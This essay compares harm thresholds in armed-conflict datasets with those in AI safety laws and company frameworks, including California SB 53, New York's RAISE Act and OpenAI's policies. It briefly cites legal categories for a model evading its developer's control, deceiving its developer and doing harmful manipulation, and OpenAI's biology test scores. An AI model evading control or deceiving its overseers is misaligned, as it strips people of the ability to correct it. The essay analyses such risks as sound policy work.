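# Harm thresholds in AI safety frameworks and incident databases: how to set, code and test them

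## What a harm threshold is and what it decides

A harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or damage above which an event or a risk counts as catastrophic, severe or reportable. In *What Is Civil War?*, the political scientist Sambanis (2004) discusses the kind of conflict that kills 600 people in one year, nobody for the next three years, and then 600 more. One common rule with a threshold of 1,000 deaths allows a researcher to record this as a civil war, while another rule with the same threshold does not.

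AI companies now write harm thresholds into their safety policies, and legislators have begun to write them into law. People who keep public databases of AI incidents must make a related decision about each new story, whether the harm is real enough, and close enough to an AI system, to include. The 600-death case suggests that the choice of number, which gets most of the public argument, decides less than one might expect. Researchers on armed conflict have had decades to find out what decides the rest.

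### Two ways of counting wars

Much of that experience comes from two data projects. J. David Singer and Melvin Small founded the first, the Correlates of War project, whose lists go back to 1816. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* sets out its current rules, which define a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. The 1,000 includes soldiers who die later of their wounds, or of disease caught in the war theatre, but not civilians.

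These rules have changed over the years. The project counted civilian deaths in civil wars until 1997, when it stopped in order to match its rules for other kinds of war. Sambanis and Sarkees disagree about whether the 1,000 deaths always had to fall within a single year. Sambanis finds at least three changes to the rules and reads some editions as adding up deaths over a whole war, but Sarkees wrote to him in 2004 that the project had never dropped the annual requirement. Anyone who borrows "the Correlates of War threshold" should therefore say which edition they mean.

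The second project is the UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset, produced jointly by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. It starts in 1946 and has a much lower threshold. A conflict enters the data when fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side, causes 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year (Pettersson, 2026, *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*). Coders label it a war when it reaches 1,000 such deaths in a year.

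The choice between those two thresholds makes a large difference. *UCDP*, an Uppsala University press release on the figures for 2025, lists 65 conflicts involving states, of which 13 were wars. A researcher who studies only wars therefore excludes four out of five of these conflicts.

Both projects also have to define onset, the point at which a dataset records a war or other episode as beginning. Onset can be later than the day the shooting starts, so the Uppsala and Oslo coders record both the date of the first battle-related death and the date on which a given spell of fighting reached 25 deaths in a year. In the conflict over Eritrea, the first deaths came in September 1961, but the yearly toll did not reach 25 until three years later. Someone looking for the cause of that conflict would study the politics of a different year depending on which date they used.

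### The six parts of a harm definition

Any definition that a coder or compliance officer can apply has to specify six things. The table lists them with the answers Sarkees and Pettersson give for the two projects.

| Part | Question | Correlates of War | UCDP/PRIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | What do coders count? | Battle-related deaths of armed personnel | Battle-related deaths |
| Number | How much is enough? | 1,000 | 25 for a conflict, 1,000 for a war |
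| Time window | Over what period do they add it up? | Twelve months, running from the start of the war | A calendar year |
| Event rule | Is this one event or several? | Fighting that resumes after more than a year is a new war | Each pair of opponents must reach 25 deaths on its own |
| Attribution rule | What ties the harm to the thing under study? | Death in combat, or from wounds or disease in the war theatre | Death from armed force between a state and another state or a named armed group |
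| Exclusions | What stays out, however large? | Civilian deaths; massacres outside combat | One-sided killing of civilians; fighting with no state involved |

The less visible parts of a threshold can each change the result that the number seems to give. In the Uppsala and Oslo data, 30 deaths between June and September make a conflict, but the same 30 spread from November to February may not, because the total could stay below 25 in both calendar years. Under the event rule, if a government fights two rebel groups over the same dispute and each fight kills 20 people, the coders record nothing for the 40 deaths, although 25 deaths in a fight with one group would have been enough.

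A definition's exclusions are easy to overlook, but they can affect a count more than the rest of the definition. Uppsala University counted roughly 244,600 people killed by organised violence in 2025. About 76,500 of them died in one-sided attacks on civilians and another 14,500 in fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels. Uppsala records these deaths, more than a third of the total, in separate categories, so they never count towards a state-based conflict, however low the threshold is set.

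AI definitions have the same parts, although their drafters do not always fill in every one. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced models, sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident" to which a model materially contributes. It also has exclusions, including one for information that anyone could find elsewhere. It has no time window, so a reader cannot tell whether a fraud that drains accounts for eighteen months is one incident or many.

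The gap extends beyond California. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions from regulators and databases. The unsolved problems it lists include when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. It adds that because one model runs in many places at once, its harm may be spread thinly over separate deployments and many people. Coders of war data seldom meet this difficulty in the same form.

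### What a threshold does in AI governance

A harm threshold in AI governance can create duties, unlike the threshold in a war dataset, which has no authority over armies. It has three functions, which are worth distinguishing even where one text combines them.

A harm threshold determines which risks a developer must plan for. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but this requirement does not cover risks too small to meet the definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet this law and European rules, includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It derives four categories of risk to manage: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

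OpenAI sets another threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, a safety policy from April 2025, which reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That dollar figure is more than a hundred times higher than the one in the other document. OpenAI treats the two documents as complementary and acknowledges that their definitions may differ. The framework may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

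Developers test models for abilities that could lead to harm such as 50 deaths, because they can't test for the deaths themselves. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that they treat as making catastrophic harm possible and as requiring safeguards. One of OpenAI's is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Developers use the harm threshold earlier, to decide which abilities to test at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria, including severity, that a danger must all meet under OpenAI's 2025 policy. An ability that could do only moderate damage would fail on severity alone, however plausible and measurable the damage was.

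Finally, a threshold can determine which events people report or record. A reporting trigger is the condition that obliges a developer to tell an authority about an event, and it is often much lower than the threshold for planning. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model qualifies if it causes one death or one bodily injury. Some kinds of deception by a model against its developer qualify even if nobody is hurt. A compliance team that used "more than 50 people" as its reporting threshold would fail to report incidents of both kinds.

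According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act linked safety incidents to harm on the order of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's list instead. The change makes sense because a high threshold can keep planning focused on the worst outcomes, but a reporting rule with the same threshold would produce almost no reports until a disaster had already happened.

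Incident databases have much lower thresholds than safety frameworks. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, with no numerical minimum for harm. Its contents are still selective, though. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events in English-language coverage and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. Editors' judgments about what is newsworthy therefore partly determine which incidents are recorded, as numerical thresholds do elsewhere.

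### How far the comparison with war goes

War data is useful mainly because researchers have tested the definitions. Much conflict research looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of conflict, such as oil wealth or inequality between ethnic groups. Researchers can run the same analysis on several lists of wars and see whether the same risk factors turn up. Sambanis did this with twelve versions of the data on when civil wars begin and when they are under way. Some conclusions changed with the coding rules, while others held up remarkably well.

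Later work was less reassuring. Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl repeated seven published studies using a new list of civil wars from 1945 to 2016 in place of the Uppsala and Oslo data. The results often weakened or reversed, according to a University of Pennsylvania summary of their article. This is good evidence that definitions matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the death toll. The new list also defines civil war differently, as a breakdown of sovereignty across a whole country, while the other data record fights between a state and particular armed groups.

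AI has no equivalent body of cases at the top of the scale. By 1982 the Correlates of War list already held 107 civil wars. Thresholds for AI catastrophe mostly concern events that have not happened, so nobody can move the line from 50 deaths to 100 and look at which catastrophes drop out. What analysts can do is estimate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, who describe the companies' existing thresholds as ad hoc, model the misuse of AI with a short formula for each route to harm:

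expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They compute this with and without AI and treat the difference as the harm AI adds. For cyberattacks, they can draw on outside estimates of total losses for the baseline, but many other inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number.

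Such estimates are also hard to apply to a legal threshold because, as Anterola and colleagues note, the formula gives an annual total, while California's law counts a single incident. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 400 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and that each success causes a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, but no single attack reaches the $1 billion threshold. Even a perfect model of this kind would therefore leave the event rule open to dispute.

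The comparison with conflict research works better for smaller harms, because AI has a long record of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 across three databases. It counted each harmful event or continuing episode, together with any lawsuits that followed, as one incident. For harms like these, coders can follow conflict researchers fairly directly by writing the rules down first, having a second person code a sample, and keeping the cases that fall short of the threshold.

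The entries are less uniform than conflict-years, however. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found twelve fully matching entries for 2025. They estimated that those twelve entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. A table that gave each entry equal weight would count a single suicide the same as a company's estimate covering a large population of users.

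War data are flawed too, so it would be unfair to hold AI records to a standard that war data don't meet. Sarkees reports that one source may give two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war, and repeats the founders' warning that their figures are "only estimates". Governments hide losses to escape blame or inflate them to win sympathy.

Warring parties have little reason to care whether a coder at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts 24 deaths or 25. An AI developer may care a good deal about which side of a threshold an event falls on, because whether it has to report the event to the authorities can depend on it. Conflict data can show how a threshold changes the record, but they are a much weaker guide to how people behave when a threshold determines their obligations.

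## What current AI frameworks and laws count as catastrophic

Most other American texts now follow California's definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The codified text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

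New York's RAISE Act has used the same definition since an amendment of March 2026, but the state cannot enforce the act until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put nearly the same words into federal law. It is still a bill, and Representative Jay Obernolte's text of 22 July 2026 leaves the bill number blank. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is model legislation, which an advocacy group drafts in the hope that a legislator will introduce it. The European Union's AI Act is in force, but its definitions follow a different pattern.

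OpenAI's two documents are company policies with different legal weight. The company publishes its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the older Preparedness Framework by choice. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework is liable to a penalty of up to $1 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an 11 September staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

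The table compares these definitions. "None" means the definition has no rule on the point, so whoever applies it has to supply one.

| Text | Kind of harm | Number | Time window | Event rule | Attribution rule | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | Frontier AI makes possible what earlier tools could not | Harm that is both gradual and remediable |
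| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Fatalities, property damage or loss | More than 50, or $1 billion | None | Single incident | Model materially contributes | None |
| California SB 53, in force | Death, serious injury, property damage or loss | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | None | Single incident | Model materially contributes, through one of three kinds of conduct | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm from other software; falls in share value |
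| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Death, serious injury, damage to rights in money or property | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | None | None | Model causes or materially enables harm, through a weapon or autonomous crime | Some harm by other people that the developer could not foresee or prevent |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | As California | As California | None | Single incident | As California | As California |
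| FRONTIER Act, bill of July 2026 | As California | As California | None | Single incident | As California, with a wider rule on weapons | As California |
| Future of Life Institute, model bill, July 2026 | Death, serious injury, property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion; no number for disruption | Any 12 months, as an alternative to one event | One event, or everything within 12 months | Model causes the harm | Narrow, single-task tools |
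| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | One death; otherwise none | None | None | AI system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | None |

### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's higher threshold came first. The original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but gave no number for people harmed, only "many individuals". Version 2, from April 2025, changed "many individuals" to thousands. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

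OpenAI added the lower threshold in 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework. It still uses the Preparedness Framework to develop its own approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts deaths and grave injuries together, and California's law counts deaths and serious injuries together. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law, but the threshold in that framework counts only "fatalities". If a chemical release killed 30 people and seriously injured 400, the count under California's law would be 430, more than eight times its threshold. Under the wording of the Frontier Governance Framework, the count would be 30, which is below the threshold.

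Omitting serious injuries was probably loose drafting rather than an attempt to escape the law. OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", so 50 fatalities is only an example of severe harm. In the same document, the company also commits to managing catastrophic risks as California defines them. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also left out injuries when they summarised the bill as covering risks of "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The wording still matters because an employee who has to classify an incident quickly may well consult the company's document before the statute. Adding "or serious injuries" would correct the omission.

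The two OpenAI documents also measure financial harm differently. The Preparedness Framework uses the phrase "economic damage", which is broader than damage to property. If a cyberattack closed several ports for two weeks and cost traders $5 billion in lost business, that would plainly be economic damage. To count it under California's law, someone would have to argue that the lost business was lost property. The law's definition of property as "tangible or intangible" leaves some room for that argument but doesn't settle it.

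OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists two further criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, but they also work like parts of a harm definition. The harm must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. A slow harm that could be remedied would fail the second condition even if it cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

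### What California's law leaves out

SB 53 reaches fewer disasters than its number suggests. An incident qualifies only if the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
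- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the second item, some large cyberattacks appear not to count. If a criminal gang used a model to break into hospital networks, directed it at every stage and caused $3 billion in damage, the damage would be three times the threshold. The attack would still appear to fall outside the definition, because the model acted under human supervision and nobody lost control of it. OpenAI's category of cyber offence is wider here, because it covers models that help malicious people carry out large attacks.

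The law's exclusions narrow the definition further. Under one of them, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. Without that rule, a week's fall in the value of one technology company's shares could exceed $1 billion by itself. The exclusion is easy to miss because it appears in the committee's September analysis but not in the definitions section that Counsel Stack reproduces. Anyone copying California's definition into a policy or codebook should include it.

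An incident that crosses SB 53's threshold does not make a developer liable for the harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told a hearing in July 2025 that it created no new liability for harms and dealt only with transparency, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The fine of up to $1 million is for breaking the law's duties on publishing, reporting and following a framework. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, blurred this distinction when it divided the maximum fine by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. A developer could owe $1 million even if nobody had been hurt, or nothing under SB 53 after a catastrophe if it had met all of those duties.

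### How California's number fell from 100 to 50

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, used the phrase "mass casualties" without giving a number of deaths, and set a damage threshold of $500 million. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and commissioned an expert report. Wiener's SB 53 put some of the report's recommendations into law.

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 had a threshold of more than 100 people and already used the $1 billion figure. Its event rule was broader than the final law's, because the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". This wording is set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's first *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the 16 July hearing.

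The number most likely fell to 50 in the Assembly's appropriations committee. The San Francisco Public Press dates the change to the amendments of 5 September, but the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the text as amended on 2 September, already has the figure of 50. The legislature's analysis is the better evidence because its staff were working directly from the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, shows that the 2 September amendments followed a vote in the appropriations committee on 29 August. That committee decides on hundreds of bills at once and, as the Public Press explains, deliberates in secret.

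Nobody involved has given a clear public reason for choosing 50. The closest thing to one is an exchange at a committee hearing, reported by the Public Press, in which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener where he had got 100 from and added, "That seems like a lot." Her objection may have led to the lower figure, but the report does not show that it did. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later told the newspaper, "We had to pick a number," but it is unclear whether he meant 100 or 50. When the newspaper asked Wiener's staff why the bill had changed and who had edited particular lines, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen amendments without explaining the new number.

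The halving is harder to explain because most of the other changes went the other way. Industry groups had pressed for a narrower bill. At the July hearing, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce asked the legislature to simplify and narrow the definition of catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee says that amendments made "to address opposition concerns" removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added exemptions. The definition changed in several places besides the number:

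| Part of the definition | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People dead or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage of more than $1 billion | To "rights in money or property" | To property, or loss of it |
| Event rule | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Model can conduct or assist in one | Model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
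| Other crimes | Limited human intervention; extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony | No meaningful human oversight; murder, assault, extortion or theft |

The lower number includes more events, but the other changes exclude some. Suppose a terrorist uses expert-level help from a model to make a toxin and poisons 70 people in one attack. The final law covers this attack, which the July text would have excluded. Now suppose the terrorist poisons 20 people in each of six cities over a month. Under the July text, those 120 victims could have been counted together as part of one scheme. Under the final law, a developer could argue that these were six separate incidents, each well below the threshold.

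Neither Wiener's office nor the committee has described the lower number as a concession in return for the narrower wording, though it could be read that way. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day.

### New York's move to California's wording

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people, when California's bill still had a similar one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and a March 2026 amendment replaced its definition with California's.

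Morrison Foerster describes the amendment as bringing New York closer to California, which could make compliance easier for developers that operate in both states. The amendment also adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The firm gives no separate reason for preferring 50 to 100. New York appears to have adopted 50 because it was part of California's definition, so the match is poor evidence that the two legislatures independently judged 50 to be right.

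New York, too, lowered its number and made its rule on adding up harm stricter. The new definition requires the harm to arise from a single incident, which the 2025 definition did not.

New York and California share a definition of catastrophic risk, and in both states harm from such a risk is one of the events that developers must report. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California.

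### The federal bill and the liability bill

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act repeats California's figures but changes the rule on weapons. California's law covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the FRONTIER Act covers any assistance that "is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. Simple instructions could therefore qualify if nobody could find them elsewhere. The hospital attack described earlier might also qualify if the model had helped the gang build its malicious software, even though people directed the attack throughout.

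The definition would also have greater consequences under the federal bill than in California, where the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion mainly determine what a developer has to write about. The bill would require very large developers to undergo assessments by independent organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

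Neither text makes anyone responsible for revising those two figures. The federal bill would let an official raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies it covers, considering inflation and other factors. That power does not extend to the harm threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers each year from 2027, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Unless legislators act, inflation will slowly lower the real value of the $1 billion threshold while the number of people stays the same.

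The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose a much heavier consequence by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims could win compensation without proving that the company had been careless or the model defective. The bill sets separate thresholds of 100 deaths and 500 serious injuries. An accident that killed 80 people and seriously injured 300 would far exceed California's combined threshold, with 380 victims, but would meet neither of the bill's.

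The institute's bill is broader in other respects. It covers significant disruption of critical infrastructure without requiring a minimum number of victims, and its thresholds apply to one event or to any period of 12 months. Ten accidents in a year that killed 12 people each would qualify, whereas a single-incident rule would cover them only if someone could show that they were one incident. The bill is the only one of these American texts with a time window. The institute's summary of the bill does not explain how it arrived at 100, 500 or 12 months.

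### Definitions that use words

People sometimes compare two concepts in the EU's AI Act with California's catastrophic risk. The first is the "serious incident", an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. Because a single death is enough, the definition is much closer to California's list of reportable incidents than to its definition of catastrophic risk.

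"Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's closer equivalent to catastrophic risk, because it determines what developers have to plan for. The act defines it as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses, so developers can't avoid it by predicting harm just below a cutoff, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a given risk is significant.

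The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names four risks that developers should always assess, the same four that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers. One of them is harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk omits it, so a developer that planned only for California's law could leave it out.

By default, the EU regulates a model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Regulators can also consider other evidence, such as whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The compute threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run, not the model's expected harm.

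Some company policies also define catastrophe with numbers, while others describe it in words. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and OpenAI later adopted the same scale. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 used more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, close to the figures in bills that legislators in California and New York were then considering. Developers often replace these documents, so a citation should give the version.

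Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 described catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity. OpenAI credits that framework as an influence on its own criteria. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 used the phrase "severe harm" without specifying a number of deaths or a dollar amount. It described its capability thresholds in more detail.

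## How a harm definition decides which model abilities are tested

To turn a harm definition into model tests, developers start with scenarios in which a model could help to cause harm on the scale they have defined. For each scenario, they identify what an attacker would find hardest and test whether the model can supply it. If it can, they add safeguards. A harm that falls outside the definition gets no scenario, so the framework gives no reason to test for it.

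OpenAI's work on the risk of biological weapons follows all of these steps, starting with the threshold of thousands of people in its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model in September, describes three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. The company keeps the details private in case they help an attacker. It believes one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists learn by doing and rarely write down, so it gave Astra four tests of that skill.

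Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. For three of the tests, this is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. For the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score that experts' most common answers would earn.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
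|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, so a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer. To avoid underestimating Astra, OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. Without that rule, Astra would have failed the tacit-knowledge test.

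Three of Astra's four scores were above the line, so OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level that requires safeguards before release. The company called this a precaution and said laboratory studies could still change the conclusion. Its safeguards include training the model to refuse, automated monitors that block dangerous answers, bans on suspicious accounts, and fuller access for research organisations it has vetted.

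These scores are linked to a number of deaths only through the scenarios. If OpenAI lowered its harm threshold from thousands of people to 50, the pass mark on the virology test would stay at 31% until someone rechecked the scenarios to see whether a smaller attack takes less skill.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability, which means measuring it in each major new model, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

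- Plausible: someone can identify a path by which the ability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the framework's threshold.
- Net new: the tools of about 2021 were not enough to cause it.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate or beyond repair.

Three areas met all five criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI put several other abilities in a lower class, "research categories", for which it is still working out the scenarios and tests.

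OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in the lower class, even though a nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people. It pointed to the difficulty of getting fissile material and to the secrecy around weapons design, which prevents anyone from studying the risk fully outside a classified setting. Only the first reason concerns how likely the harm is, since being unable to test for a harm doesn't make it less likely.

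OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, even though faster research does not kill anyone directly, because it is concerned that new abilities and risks could emerge faster than its staff could identify and control them. Its willingness to track an ability that would cause harm indirectly makes its treatment of persuasion harder to explain.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. Its highest threshold, as quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests.

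OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned persuasion to other parts of the company's safety work, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they failed, but the same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm. That definition may be the reason, because a campaign that swung a national election could affect millions of people without killing thousands of them or causing a measurable loss of hundreds of billions of dollars.

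Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but doubts that it could cope with a model able to persuade almost anyone. Mowshowitz argues that a developer should be "tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems". This is a good objection to OpenAI's first reason, because a company can support action by society and still measure how persuasive its models are. It is less effective against the second, because someone who accepts a definition based on deaths and financial damage would have to show how persuasion leads to either on the scale the definition requires.

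OpenAI (2026) brought the subject back on 28 May, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework with "harmful manipulation" among the risks. OpenAI uses the term for influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to distort what people believe and do. OpenAI does not say which law made it add the category, but the European rules are the likely reason, since California's definition omits manipulation. The EU's code lists the risk explicitly, so manipulation did not have to reach any number of deaths to qualify.

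Manipulation's place on the list has not yet led to the same kind of testing. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, has set no ability levels for it, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In the Preparedness section of the Astra system card, OpenAI assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not manipulation.

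Monitoring has some value because an influence operation may involve many accounts over several weeks and be easier to spot in real use than in a laboratory. But by then the public already has the model. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer tests for a risk should ask to see the test, because a framework that mentions the risk is weak evidence that a test exists.

### The risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers for each of the better-developed risks. The table paraphrases the tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical threats.

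| Tier | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no better than public sources, or material technical help with live attacks that use known methods | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Substantial help to small organisations, by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful software flaws and their exploitation | Enough help for a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat |
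| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering for a biological threat without human help |

Most of these descriptions concern how much a model helps an attacker, although Tier 3 also covers a model that does the work alone. None includes a number of deaths or dollars. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat, almost word for word, the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. That framework mentions "millions of deaths" beside the Critical threshold for biology, but as a possible consequence, and a model can reach the threshold without anyone estimating a death toll. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during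 development.

Google DeepMind ties harm and ability together more closely. Under its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the misuse thresholds when its help to attackers would add expected harm on a severe scale. Testers therefore have to judge the size of the harm as well as the model's skill, and a change in the meaning of "severe" should move all of these thresholds. But the company gives no number for "severe", so outsiders would struggle to see such a change. The same version has a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

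### Whether a threshold of 50 deaths should move the tiers

A framework with a lower harm threshold should also cover attacks that need less help from a model. Suppose a gang uses a model to adapt a well-known attack to a payments company with outdated software, and causes $2 billion in losses. The model's help could belong in Tier 1, the lowest tier, which includes material assistance with known methods. Leaving it there is reasonable if severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, but harder to justify if severe harm starts at $1 billion, as in the Frontier Governance Framework.

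The argument for moving the biological and chemical tiers is weaker. Tier 2 covers known threats without specifying their size, so a toxin that could kill 60 people already counts if the model enables a novice to make it. The gap is in help given to experts. OpenAI's examples of Tier 1 help include fixing common failures and giving step-by-step procedures, which might be all a trained chemist needs to kill 60 people. Killing thousands would probably take more help.

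California's attribution rule can be used to defend leaving the tiers unchanged. The law covers only expert-level assistance with these weapons, and OpenAI's example of Tier 2 help is information like that from a conversation with a specialist. The gang's attack on the payments company would probably not count under the law, because people directed it, as in the earlier hospital example. This defence works for California's definition but not for OpenAI's own threshold, which includes any material contribution by a model to $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

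OpenAI has not said whether it relies on this defence, or why the same ability levels suit both of its harm definitions. It could answer both questions in the revision it promised in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

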